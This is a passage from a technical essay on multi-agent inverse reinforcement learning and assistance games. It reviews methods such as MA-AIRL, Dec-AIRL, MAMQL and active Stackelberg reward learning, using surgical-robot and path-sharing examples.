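Here g^i is the estimated reward, and Φ^i is a learned shaping function like the one in the mud example. Including Φ^i gives the network somewhere to put shaping terms, so that they are less likely to end up in the reward. Training then repeats four steps:

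1. The program runs all the copies together in a simulator and records what happens.
2. Each discriminator receives a mixture of recorded and simulated steps. For each step it sees the state, agent i's action and the next state, along with the probability that the copy gives to that action. The program adjusts g^i and Φ^i to raise D^i on the demonstrations and lower it on the copies' behaviour.
3. Each copy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward log D^i − log(1 − D^i), which simplifies to f^i − log q^i(a^i|s). This pays the copy for actions that the demonstrators take more often than it does.
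4. Once the copies have stopped improving, the program discards Φ^i and returns g^i as the reward.

In the path example, suppose a copy starts by taking each lane half the time, while the demonstrator takes the dry lane 62.4% of the time. A fully trained discriminator gives 0.56 for the dry lane and 0.43 for the wet lane. The copy then earns 0.22 for the dry lane and −0.29 for the wet one, so it shifts towards the dry lane. When it reaches 62.4%, the discriminator gives 0.5 and the copy earns 0 for both lanes. But f is still −0.47 for the dry lane and −0.98 for the wet lane, which still shows the preference for the dry lane.

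That preference is worth about half a point, which is the dry lane's average advantage when the other person takes the dry lane 62.4% of the time (0.376 × 3 − 0.624 × 1 ≈ 0.5). The inferred reward contains only this average, not the separate payoffs of 3 and 1. If the other person moved to the wet lane for good, the dry lane would be worth 3 points more, but the difference in inferred reward would still be half a point. Yu and colleagues' derivation lets f depend on everyone's actions, but this doesn't solve the problem when people choose independently in a single round, because the best f is still the logarithm of the agent's own policy once the copies match the demonstrators.

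In the tests, simulated agents moved around a plane, and the programs learned from 200 episodes of 50 steps each. When three agents had to cover three landmarks, the experts scored −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5, MAGAIL −52.8 and random movement −391. In a game where an adversary tried to keep an agent from its target, the rewards inferred by MA-AIRL had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MAGAIL. These correlations measure how well the inferred rewards rate play in the original game, but they do not show whether the rewards would still be right with a partner who behaves differently.

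All the demonstrators in those tests were programs. In *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020) instead used recordings of real highway traffic and of aircraft near airports. They gave all agents one reward function with a hidden variable that captures differences between agents. The hidden variable reduced the average error in predicted position from 5.03 to 4.93 metres for cars and from 670 to 596 metres for aircraft. They note that a learned reward is hard to check when nobody knows the true one. The position errors test the reward only indirectly, through the learned policies.

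Real recordings are expensive, so later work has tried to learn more from each one. In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) add rotated and mirrored copies of the demonstrations to the training data. They prove that this cannot raise the upper bound on the reward error, provided the agents would behave the same way in a rotated or mirrored scene. This assumption is reasonable for robots on an open floor, but less so for a right-handed surgeon, who may move differently in a mirrored scene.

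### A robot that takes one person's place

MA-AIRL lets every policy depend on the full state, including things that only one agent can see, but a robot working with a person doesn't have access to the full state. In *Dec-AIRL*, Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) studied people who sort onions on a conveyor and throw away the blemished ones. The robot cannot see the far side of the onion in the person's hand. If it wrongly predicts that the person will throw that onion away, it may put its own onion back on the conveyor at the same time as the person does, and their hands collide.

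Dec-AIRL learns from recordings of two people, and the robot later takes one person's place. It assumes that both people want the same thing, so it trains one discriminator on their joint states and actions. During training, a network that estimates future reward also receives this joint information, but each policy receives only what its own agent could observe. The algorithm returns log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, where D is the discriminator's output. This reward tends to 0 as the policies come to imitate the people perfectly. The robot doesn't need the reward because it runs only its own learned policy, but a developer who wanted to train a different robot on it would have a problem.

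Suresh and colleagues first simulated a robot arm feeding a patient, with small errors in the robot's observations of the patient. The table gives averages over 100 feedings. Like MA-AIRL, Co-GAIL is an adversarial imitation method that assumes access to the full state.

| Method | Steps to finish | Unwanted contacts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
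| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

The comparison favours Dec-AIRL because the errors affect information that the other two methods assume to be perfect, though a real robot would face such errors too.

In the onion-sorting task, four pairs of people each sorted ten batches, which gave about 25,000 recorded steps. In a test on 2,304 states, the policy from Dec-AIRL led to 27 conflicts over the conveyor, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL. A physical robot then sorted five batches of ten onions with members of the laboratory. The human-robot team binned 75% of the blemished onions with Dec-AIRL and 60% with MA-AIRL, while two people binned 100%. The physical test is weak evidence that Dec-AIRL sorts better, because both human-robot teams binned a reported average of three blemished onions per batch, and the average number they missed differed by only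 one.

The people in that test also followed a fixed sorting routine, so the experiment shows that the robot can work with a person who behaves as expected. It does not show what happens when a person behaves differently because their partner is a robot. If a teammate departs from the recorded behavior, Suresh and colleagues propose further reinforcement learning while the robot works, starting from the learned policy.

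### Learning values without a discriminator

Adversarial training is slow because the discriminators and the copies keep changing in response to each other. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, removed the discriminator. Their method, MAMQL, learns the value of each agent's action averaged over what the others do. For the human, this is

Q̄^H(s, a^H) = Σ π^R(a^R|s) Q^H(s, a^H, a^R),

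summed over the robot's actions. The human's policy is then Boltzmann-rational with respect to Q̄^H, as in the induced environment. The program adjusts Q̄^H until this policy fits the demonstrations, and then subtracts the discounted value of the next state. What remains is the average immediate reward r̄(s, a^H).

In its last step, MAMQL fits a reward for each combination of actions so that the average of these rewards equals r̄. Many sets of rewards have the same average, as with the surgeon and the moving camera, so the choice among them depends on a penalty term in the program.

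Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or purple gems for 6 points if both agents stand on purple gems at once. In Overcooked, two cooks have 50 steps to make and deliver onion soup. In the driving task, four cars cross a junction, earning 2 points for arriving and losing 4 for a collision. One baseline was IQ-Learn, the single-agent method that MAMQL builds on. They ran it separately for each agent and also in a joint version that takes in all agents' actions.

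| Method | Gems (per agent) | Overcooked | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, joint | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, separate | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the expert in two tasks and earned about half the expert's reward in Overcooked. It converged in 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for joint IQ-Learn. The squared error of its inferred rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. MA-AIRL did surprisingly poorly. It came close to the experts in Yu and colleagues' own tests, but here it did worse than cloning on Gems and driving. It may handle these tasks badly, or it may have needed different settings. The demonstrators were again trained programs, and Haynam and colleagues acknowledge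 that people have biases their model may miss.

### Why copying the recordings is not enough

These experiments mostly measure how well the copies do when they play with each other or with the original experts. A deployed robot uses only its half of the learned pair, q^R, and a real person takes the place of q^H. That person can do things that nobody did in the recordings.

Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, separate two ways of judging the copies. The **value gap** is the most that any agent loses when the copies replace the demonstrators:

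max_i [V^i(π^H, π^R) − V^i(q^H, q^R)].

The **Nash gap** is the most that any agent could gain by abandoning its copied policy while the other agent keeps to its own:

max_i [max_π' V^i(π', q^−i) − V^i(q^H, q^R)],

where q^−i is the other agent's copy. According to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), Waugh and colleagues were the first to use the Nash gap as the goal of imitation, in single-round games, and Tang and colleagues brought it to games with many steps. Keeping the value gap small is much like ordinary imitation with one agent, but a policy with no value gap at all can have a huge Nash gap.

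This invented example has the same structure as Tang and colleagues' counterexample. Ann and Ben take turns using the dry lane of the path, so each alternates between scoring 3 and 1. If Ann took the dry lane on Ben's turn, they would block each other once, and Ben would then take the dry lane every time. Ann knows this, so she never tries it. A robot trained on recordings of Ben learns to take turns perfectly. But the recordings never show how Ben reacts to a stolen turn, so the robot could still learn to give way forever after someone first steals its turn.

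With γ = 0.99, taking turns is worth about 200 points to Ann. If she steals the robot's first turn, she scores 0 once and 3 in every later encounter, for a total of about 297. Even though the robot copied the recordings without error, it can lose half its reward per encounter. The loss grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future encounters that matter. Tang and colleagues responded with two interactive algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, which can reduce the Nash gap because they do not rely on fixed recordings alone.

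Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, studied what can still be guaranteed when learning from fixed recordings. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, credit them with the first upper bound on how much an agent could gain by deviating from policies learned by behavioural cloning. The bound multiplies the copying error by a coefficient that reflects how much more often a deviating agent would visit a situation than the demonstrators did. If Ann and Ben had spent 1% of their time in situations that follow a stolen turn, and a deviating Ann would spend nearly all of hers there, that ratio would be about 100. In the example they spent no time there, so the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Even when the coefficient is finite, it is generally too hard to compute.

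Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr prove that exact copying produces a Nash equilibrium if the demonstrators were in one and their recordings cover every state. The copies have to match the actions as well as the states. In one example, two cooperating agents move among three states. The experts choose matching actions and earn an average of 2/3 per step. A pair of copies that choose different actions loses 1 per step but visits every state exactly as often as the experts, so a program that checked only state visits would not detect the difference. With γ = 0.99, one copy could gain at least 167 points by switching to the expert's action.

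Real copies always contain some error. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr show that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with that error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even for someone who knows the whole game and the size of the error. No fast general method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium, so the consequences of the error are hard to assess.

They obtain a usable guarantee when every demonstrator has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. For n agents with copying error ε,

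Nash gap ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)².

The error ε is the sum of the differences in action probabilities, averaged over the states the demonstrators visited. With two agents, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the Nash gap can be at most 20. Guaranteeing a gap of 1 or less requires an ε of at most 0.0025. If a demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, the copy can then take a different action in at most about one of every 800 decisions. At γ = 0.99, the limit is about one in 80,000. The bound describes the worst case, and copies may do much better in practice.

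Without dominant strategies, the bound needs an extra term for how far an agent's best response moves when the others' policies change slightly. In the path example, how far it moves depends on the equilibrium. If the robot always takes the dry lane, the human's best response is the wet lane. This remains true as long as the robot's copy takes the dry lane more than 75% of the time, so small copying errors are harmless. But if each takes the dry lane exactly 75% of the time, any error by one makes the other's best response jump to always taking one lane. Rewarding the agents for acting somewhat randomly smooths these jumps. Agents that cooperate closely rarely have dominant strategies. For example, the surgeon should cut if the camera will stay steady and wait if it will move.

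## What behaviour reveals and why the robot should vary its own policy

If a person's partner always follows the same policy, an observer cannot determine all of the person's preferences from recordings, however long the recordings are. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can calculate exactly which preferences remain undetermined. The same calculation shows what a robot can learn by changing its own behaviour.

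### What the log odds determine

In a single-round game, a Boltzmann-rational human who knows π^R chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(η r̄(a)), where r̄(a) is the reward for a averaged over the robot's actions. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

ln[π^H(a)/π^H(b)] = η [r̄(a) − r̄(b)].

The observer can estimate the log odds on the left side by counting how often the human takes each action. A human with n actions has n − 1 independent log odds, so even unlimited data gives the observer only n − 1 numbers, each a difference between two averages.

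Bergerault and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(a^H, a^R; θ) = θ·φ(a^H, a^R). Write ψ(a) for the features of the human's action a, averaged over π^R. Every action a other than a reference action b then gives one linear equation:

[ψ(a) − ψ(b)]·θ = (1/η) ln[π^H(a)/π^H(b)].

The differences in square brackets form a matrix M(π^R) with one row per equation. The equations have exactly one solution when M has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent. This rank condition can hold only if the human has more than d actions.

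The surgeon with the moving camera has two actions, so M has one row. Fix the payoff of waiting at 0, and let x be the payoff of cutting under a steady camera and y the payoff under a moving one. If the camera is steady with probability p, the only equation is

px + (1 − p)y = (1/η) × (log odds of cutting).

At p = 0.5 she cuts half the time, so x + y = 0. The pairs (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2) all fit. In general, the observer can add to θ any vector v with Mv = 0 without changing the predicted behaviour.

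Two other ambiguities remain even if the rank condition holds. The log odds depend on η times the reward, so a surgeon with half the payoffs and twice the η makes the same choices. This doesn't affect predictions of what she will do, but it matters when the hospital weighs her reward against something else, such as keeping a robot arm occupied.

The other ambiguity concerns rewards that depend only on the robot's action. Suppose a camera that follows the instrument also spares the surgeon's eyes, which is worth 3 points whether she cuts or waits. Those points raise the value of both options equally, so the robot could never infer them from her choices, whatever its camera policy. But they change what the robot should do, because always following would earn −0.24 + 3 = 2.76 per decision, compared with 1.76 for always holding steady. To learn about them, the robot would have to ask her or let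 her choose the camera's policy. Bergerault and colleagues avoid the problem because their robot has its own known reward and needs to predict only how the human will respond.

### How noise narrows the feasible set

Behaviour without noise reveals even less about rewards. If a person always takes one action in a Nash equilibrium, this shows only that the action is at least as good for them as the alternatives. The feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, is large and always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere. According to Bergerault and colleagues, Freihaut and Ramponi showed in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the feasible sets may not reveal whether the agents are cooperating or competing. For example, if two people each walk on the left half the time and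 on the right half the time, they may both want to be on the same side, or one may want to be on the same side while the other tries to avoid it.

In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) studied how much data an observer needs to estimate the whole feasible set. For exact Nash equilibria, the amount can be infinite. If a surgeon always cuts, cutting must be at least as good as waiting. If she waits once in 10,000 decisions, the two must be exactly equally good, because a perfectly rational person never takes a worse action. That one rare action rules out most of the feasible set, and an observer must watch about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing it.

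The problem becomes solvable if every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability π_min. For n actions per player, error ε and failure probability δ, Barbara and colleagues prove that some games still require a number of observations of order

ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + ln(1/δ))/ε².

The first term is the data needed to find out which actions the players use, and the second is the data needed to estimate how often they use them. If the players are only within α of their best responses, the set changes less abruptly, but the required data grows in proportion to 1/α, so more observations are needed when the players are closer to equilibrium.

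The Nash model implies that the surgeon who waits once in 10,000 decisions is indifferent between cutting and waiting. Under the Boltzmann model with η = 1, her log odds of cutting are about 9.2, so cutting is worth 9.2 points more than waiting. The same recording leads to both conclusions, so the observer's assumption about mistakes matters a great deal when mistakes are rare.

If the Boltzmann model is right, the surgeon's mistakes are useful because her cutting rate then shows how strong her preference is, at least relative to η. A perfectly rational surgeon would cut whenever the camera was steady more than half the time, whether her payoffs were 2 and −2 or 20 and −20. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2022) called this advantage of noisy choices "the blessing of bounded rationality". According to Bergerault and colleagues, it allows algorithms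 whose data requirements do not grow exponentially with the number of actions on either side.

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, both players' choices depend on a single payoff table. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this to get equations from both players. If the players have m and n actions and are in a quantal response equilibrium, the observer has m + n − 2 equations. A five-by-five game yields eight equations for 25 payoffs, so the observer still needs to describe the payoffs using at most eight feature weights. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique exactly when the matrix combining both players' equations has full rank. Their method estimates both policies from the recorded actions and then solves the equations by least squares. A robot in an operating theatre cannot get additional equations from its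 own actions this way, because its programmed choices give no evidence about what the surgeon wants.

Noise also makes behaviour easier to predict from a reward, but the prediction is not always unique. A Boltzmann-rational human has exactly one response to a given π^R, but when both sides respond to each other, there can still be several equilibria. The game with a dry lane worth 3 and a wet lane worth 1 has one quantal response equilibrium at η = 1 but three at η = 3. In one of the three, each person takes the dry lane about 69% of the time. In the other two, one person almost always takes the dry lane and the other takes it about 5% of the time. Even an observer who knew the exact payoffs would not know which equilibrium to expect.

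### The same person with different partners

In games with several steps, shaping adds a further ambiguity, which a change in the partner's behaviour can help resolve. Suppose a walker who doesn't mind mud chooses between a field and a path, and the gate to the field is always open. A rival hypothesis adds 5 points for heading to the gate and subtracts 5 for crossing the field. These amounts cancel, so both hypotheses predict the same choices. Now suppose a security robot locks the gate four evenings in five. Under the rival hypothesis, the walker would gain 5 points on every attempt but lose 5 on only one in five, for an average net gain of 4. With η = 1, that hypothesis predicts that the walker will head for the field 97% of the time, but the actual rate is 35%. A few evenings of observation would be enough to reject it.

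Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a general version of this for people observed in different groups. Each agent in their model has an intrinsic reward and an altruism level λ. For two agents,

R_i = r_i + λ_i r_j,

so λ = 0 describes a selfish agent and λ = −1 one who values harming the other as much as helping itself. If an observer sees only one group, shaping remains possible even when every λ is known. Seeing a selfish agent in two groups determines its intrinsic reward up to a constant, provided the two partners change the transition probabilities in sufficiently different ways. For other agents, the observer must also see their partners in two groups. In the best case, one extra person and three groups are enough.

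The result assumes that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. A surgeon who is patient with trainees and short with senior colleagues would violate the second assumption. But the main idea also applies to a robot, which can act as several different partners by changing its policy.

### Changing the camera's policy

Suppose the robot has held the camera steady half the time and now announces that it will always do so. The surgeon now cuts 88% of the time. This gives x = ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. The old equation was x + y = 0, so y ≈ −2.

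The second policy should also differ enough from the first to change the surgeon's behaviour substantially. If the robot had moved from 50% steady to 60%, the two equations would still have had a unique solution in principle, but the surgeon's cutting rate would have changed only from 50% to 60%, which is hard to measure precisely. With 100 decisions under each policy, the estimate of x − y, whose true value is 4, would have a standard error of about 2.9. If the two policies were "always steady" and "always follow", the same number of decisions would give a standard error of about 0.44. Matching that precision with the smaller change would take more than forty times as many decisions.

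### An algorithm that chooses its own tests

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault et al., 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm for repeated Stackelberg games. The robot leads, and the human responds with one action in each round.

They judge the inferred reward by the policy it leads the robot to choose. Let J(π^R) be the robot's average reward once the human has responded to π^R. The **Stackelberg sub-optimality** of π^R is

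SubOpt(π^R) = max_π J(π) − J(π^R).

Regret uses a similar formula but keeps the human's policy fixed. When the camera always follows the instrument, the surgeon cuts 12% of the time and the average reward is −0.24. If she kept cutting that often, a steady camera would raise the average reward to 0.24, so the regret is 0.48. But she would respond to the steady camera by cutting more, which would raise it to 1.76, so the sub-optimality is 2.

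Bergerault and colleagues' impossibility proof uses two followers whom the robot cannot tell apart if its policy is fixed. In surgical terms, suppose the robot wants as many cuts as possible and holds the camera steady with probability p. For the first surgeon, cutting is better than waiting by 1 − p when the camera is steady and worse by p when it moves. The second surgeon has the opposite preferences. For both surgeons, the average difference between cutting and waiting is zero, so both cut half the time.

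If the robot now holds steady with probability q, the average advantage of cutting is q − p for the first surgeon and p − q for the second. The robot should always hold steady for one and never for the other. For any q, its sub-optimalities for the two surgeons sum to at least 1/(1 + e^(−η)) − 1/2. With η = 1 this is 0.23, so the robot loses at least 0.115 cuts per decision with at least one of them. Such a pair exists for every p, so changing the fixed mix would not solve the problem.

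The algorithm therefore varies the policy. At the start, the robot knows the features, η, its own reward and an upper limit S on the length of θ. It then goes through these steps:

1. During a warm-up, the robot tries its actions according to a schedule that it computed in advance. The schedule ensures that the human's responses carry some information about every combination of weights that could affect them.
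2. The robot computes θ̂, the weights that give the observed human actions the highest probability. This is a maximum likelihood estimate.
3. For each policy it could try next, the robot computes the Fisher information, I(π^R) = η² Cov[ψ(a^H)]. The covariance is over the human's predicted actions. It is large when the human is likely to choose between actions with very different features.
4. The robot adds up the information from all past rounds in a matrix G and picks the policy with the largest trace(G⁻¹ I(π^R)). This favours policies that would reveal something the earlier rounds did not.
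5. The robot observes the human's response, adds it to the data and returns to step 2.

After K rounds, the robot computes the best policy for its final estimate.

In the camera example, suppose the robot has seen 100 decisions under the half-steady policy, 50 of them cuts. Payoffs of x = y = 0 are one estimate that fits. G has no inverse yet, because the data contains no information about x − y, so the robot adds 1 to each diagonal entry. Another decision under the half-steady policy then scores 0.009 in step 4, and a decision under "always steady" scores 0.13. "Always follow" also scores 0.13, so the robot will try one of these two policies.

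Bergerault and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after a long enough warm-up, the sub-optimality is at most of order R_max d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here R_max is the largest reward the robot can earn or lose in a round. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For 32 or more features and K ≥ 4d, there is a game in which every algorithm has an expected sub-optimality of at least

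(1/44) R_max √(d/K)

for some value of the human's weights. In this game the robot has d actions, and only one of them makes the human slightly more willing to do what the robot wants. The robot has to find that action from noisy responses.

Both bounds shrink as 1/√K, so halving the loss takes four times as many rounds. They differ by a factor of √d, which leaves open how quickly the problem gets harder as the number of features grows. Bergerault and colleagues also state an average bound of order √(d/K), which would close the gap, but the high-probability bound does not imply it.

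The guarantee requires a warm-up of order ηS e^(2ηS) n d² ln(1/δ), where n is the number of human actions. For the surgeon, ηS is at least 2.8, and the terms before the logarithm come to about 6,500 decisions. If she were twice as reliable, with η = 2, they would come to about 3.7 million. A reliable surgeon rarely takes the worse action, so the robot has to wait longer to see how often she does. This is a worst-case requirement, but the algorithm can run with a short warm-up or none.

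The earlier method in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also chooses the leader's actions to learn about a noisy follower. According to Bergerault and colleagues, its analysis covers only the case where the amount of data grows without limit.

### Rangers and poachers

Bergerault and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules. A poacher knows how often they use each schedule and picks one of 23 places. The poacher's reward depends on how valuable the place is and how much of it the patrols cover. In the true reward, full coverage removes two thirds of a place's value. The algorithm receives the reward's three features but not their weights.

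They compared it with two methods that also control the patrols. One picks a random patrol policy each round, and the other picks one at random and keeps it. Three other baselines learn from an expert who already plays an equilibrium, including a version of Liao and colleagues' least-squares method that also observes the rangers' actions. All results are averages over 50 runs.

The active algorithm matched or beat every baseline on the original task. Its advantage was clearer when the rangers' goals changed after training, such as when they had to protect different parts of the park. On the original task, maximum likelihood with a fixed expert came close. This is unsurprising because a poacher with 23 options provides 22 equations for three unknown weights, so even one patrol policy can satisfy the rank condition. The simulation therefore shows that choosing policies actively can save data,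 but it does not test the case where a fixed policy makes learning impossible.

A second experiment comes closer to that case. The human has two actions, and only one of the robot's m actions affects the human's reward. That action earns the robot 1 if the human cooperates, and every other action earns it a safe 0.75. The human would cooperate 88% of the time, so the risky action is better. But a robot that believed the human was indifferent would expect only 0.5 from the risky action, so it would choose a safe one and never learn that the human would usually cooperate. The active algorithm found the informative action faster than the random baselines, which fell further behind as m grew.

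All the followers were simulated and responded exactly as the model assumes. The guarantees also cover only single-round games with known features and a known η. Bergerault and colleagues list multi-step games as an open problem.

The assumption that the human knows each new policy is especially hard to meet in practice. Suppose the camera alternates between "always steady" and "always follow" from one decision to the next without the surgeon knowing. To her, the camera is steady half the time, so she cuts half the time. The robot has used two policies, but her behaviour still provides only one equation. If the robot assumes that she knew the policy each time, it will wrongly infer that she doesn't care what the camera does. To learn from a new policy, the robot must therefore announce it or keep it in place until she notices.

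### Tests that last a whole episode

Kleine Büning and colleagues study a cooperative game with many steps, in which the robot keeps the same policy throughout each episode. They prove that if the human responds optimally and the robot can give the human any transition probabilities, the human's response to one well-chosen robot policy is enough to determine the reward, up to positive scaling and an added constant.

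This doesn't contradict Bergerault and colleagues' impossibility result, because in the cooperative game the reward depends only on the state and the robot sees what the human would do in every state. The robot cannot pick the right policy in advance, since that policy depends on the reward it is trying to find, but it can guess a reward and check the guess in one episode. Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that few robots could control the environment this completely.

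The practical algorithm needs less control. After each episode, the robot adds Ng and Russell's inequalities for the human's new response to those from earlier episodes. It then uses linear programming with a randomly chosen objective to find a reward that satisfies all of them, and follows the optimal policy for that reward in the next episode. If the human's response shows that the guessed reward was wrong, the new inequalities rule it out.

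The robot's average loss per episode goes to zero if every guess about the reward that leads to a bad joint policy also wrongly predicts the human's response. Without this condition, the robot could act on a wrong reward forever because the human keeps doing what that reward predicts. Kleine Büning and colleagues do not prove how quickly the loss falls.

In the main maze test, a simulated human steers a cart through a seven-by-seven grid to collect three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and the robot can unlock two doors at a time. Within a few episodes, the robot lost much less reward than a standard IRL program that had seen only the human's response to the first maze. The Bayesian version also lost much less when the human was noisy. More recordings from the first maze helped somewhat, but recordings from new mazes helped much more. These results are averages over only five and ten runs.

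Kleine Büning and colleagues count the reward lost in every episode, including those in which the robot is still learning. Bergerault and colleagues score only the final policy, so their objective does not penalise tests that are informative but harmful, even in surgery, where each test involves a patient.

### What a test costs in surgery

Some tests risk little reward. Suppose the camera robot shares the surgeon's reward and considers it equally likely that she prefers a steady or a moving camera. If it announces that it will hold steady, they earn 1.76 per decision if she likes this and −0.24 if she doesn't, for an average of 0.76. The old policy earned 0, so the test is worth running for its immediate reward alone. The possible loss is small because a surgeon who dislikes the new policy mostly waits.

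If the robot switches without telling her, she keeps cutting half the time until she notices. Meanwhile, they lose a full point per decision if she dislikes the new policy, and the robot learns nothing about which surgeon she is. Announcing the switch therefore makes the test safer and more informative.

Other tests are unacceptable no matter what they would reveal. In the traction example, starting the delicate step has a payoff of 3 for the surgeon if the robot keeps holding the tissue and −3 if it lets go. The quickest way to measure the second payoff is to announce that the robot will always let go and see how often she starts anyway. About 22 decisions would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of 1. But no hospital would allow this, because any patient in those 22 cases could be injured.

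Suppose the hospital allows only policies that keep hold at least 90% of the time. The robot can still compare 90% with 100%, and the rank condition is still met, but the surgeon would start the step 92% of the time in one case and 95% in the other. To estimate the payoff of letting go, the robot would need about 3,100 decisions under each policy for the same precision. Even a 10% chance of letting go may be too dangerous.

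If the robot will never let go deliberately, it may not need to know exactly how bad that would be. The hospital can start from the camera and traction policies it would be willing to use and test only for preferences that would change which one it chooses. Telling two specific kinds of surgeon apart may take two or three decisions, while measuring every payoff precisely may take hundreds.

Existing records may also contain enough variation. If the surgeon has worked with several assistants, some of whom hold the camera more steadily than others, each assistant provides a different equation. This works only if she knew their habits and her payoffs were the same with all of them. A simulator is another safe option, although she may take more risks when there is no patient.

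A surgeon who is still getting used to a robot changes her expectations of it, and so her behaviour, even if the robot's policy stays fixed. In the traction example, eight successful holds raised her estimate that the robot would keep hold from 0.5 to 0.9, and her rate of starting the step from 50% to 92%. Let x be her payoff if the robot holds and y her payoff if it lets go. With η = 1, her early choices give 0.5x + 0.5y = 0 and her later ones give 0.9x + 0.1y = 2.4, so x = 3 and y = −3. The observer has learned her payoff for the robot letting go, although it never did.

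*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses the same kind of evidence to infer payoff rules from agents that are still learning. It models how each agent updates its estimate of every action, then finds the payoffs that best explain the whole sequence of choices. An and Du prove that differences in payoff are identifiable if the agents' choices follow a Boltzmann model, and they test the method on simulated learners. With a real surgeon, the observer would also have to know how quickly she comes to trust the robot. If her estimate had risen only to 0.7 by the time she was starting the step 92% of the time, the same calculation would give payoffs of 6 and −6.

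## Treating human and robot as partners with one shared reward

In the surgical examples, the surgeon responds to the robot but never tries to inform it. If she knew the robot was learning from her, she might cut more often under a steady camera to make her preference obvious. Single-agent IRL would count the extra cuts as part of the preference. The assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), allows for her motive to inform the robot, because human and robot share a reward function that only the human knows.

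### Making coffee for someone else

One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' two objections to ordinary IRL is that if a robot adopts the reward function it infers from a person, it will seek the same things for itself. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot that copies its owner's morning routine by washing its own face and then trying to drink a cup of coffee. The owner would prefer a robot that makes the coffee while they wash.

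The assistance game avoids this mistake because its reward function, r(s, a^H, a^R; θ), gives points when the human has coffee, whoever made it. The robot always aims to maximise this function at the true θ, and watching the human changes only its estimate of θ.

The other objection, that standard IRL has no place for teaching by the human or active learning by the robot, is harder to answer. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never show where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. The robot might also benefit from asking what a button does or trying to make a cup under supervision.

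### The game and who knows what

Formally, an assistance game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩.

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), illustrates the parts of the problem with a cooking task. A human and a robot prepare a meal together, but the robot doesn't know which meal the human wants. A sandwich takes two pieces of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one piece of bread, one of meat and two tomatoes.

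| Part | Meaning | In the cooking task |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | How much of each ingredient is ready (0, 1 or 2) |
| A^H, A^R | Actions of the human and the robot | Prepare bread, meat or a tomato, or do nothing |
| T | Transition probabilities | Each action adds one unit of an ingredient |
| Θ | Possible values of θ | Sandwich or soup |
| r | Shared reward | 1 when the meal the human wants is ready, otherwise 0 |
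| P₀ | Distribution over the starting state and θ | Nothing is ready, and both meals are equally likely |
| γ | Discount factor | Makes an earlier meal worth more |

A random draw from P₀ sets the starting state and θ, and θ then stays fixed. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀ and see every state and action. At each step they act at the same time and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so the robot cannot work out θ from the rewards it has collected.

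Some of these assumptions are strong. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged on AXRP that people may not know their own θ at the start. For example, someone who has never tried tea or coffee has to taste both before their choice reveals much about which they prefer. In one of the four reviews of the CIRL paper published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016), the reviewer found it strange that both players know P₀ and suggested treating it as the robot's own prior belief. That reading is natural, but the human would still need to know the robot's prior to predict what the robot will conclude from an action.

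### Why teaching and asking pay

Nothing in r rewards teaching, asking or learning. They occur because they raise the reward that both players share.

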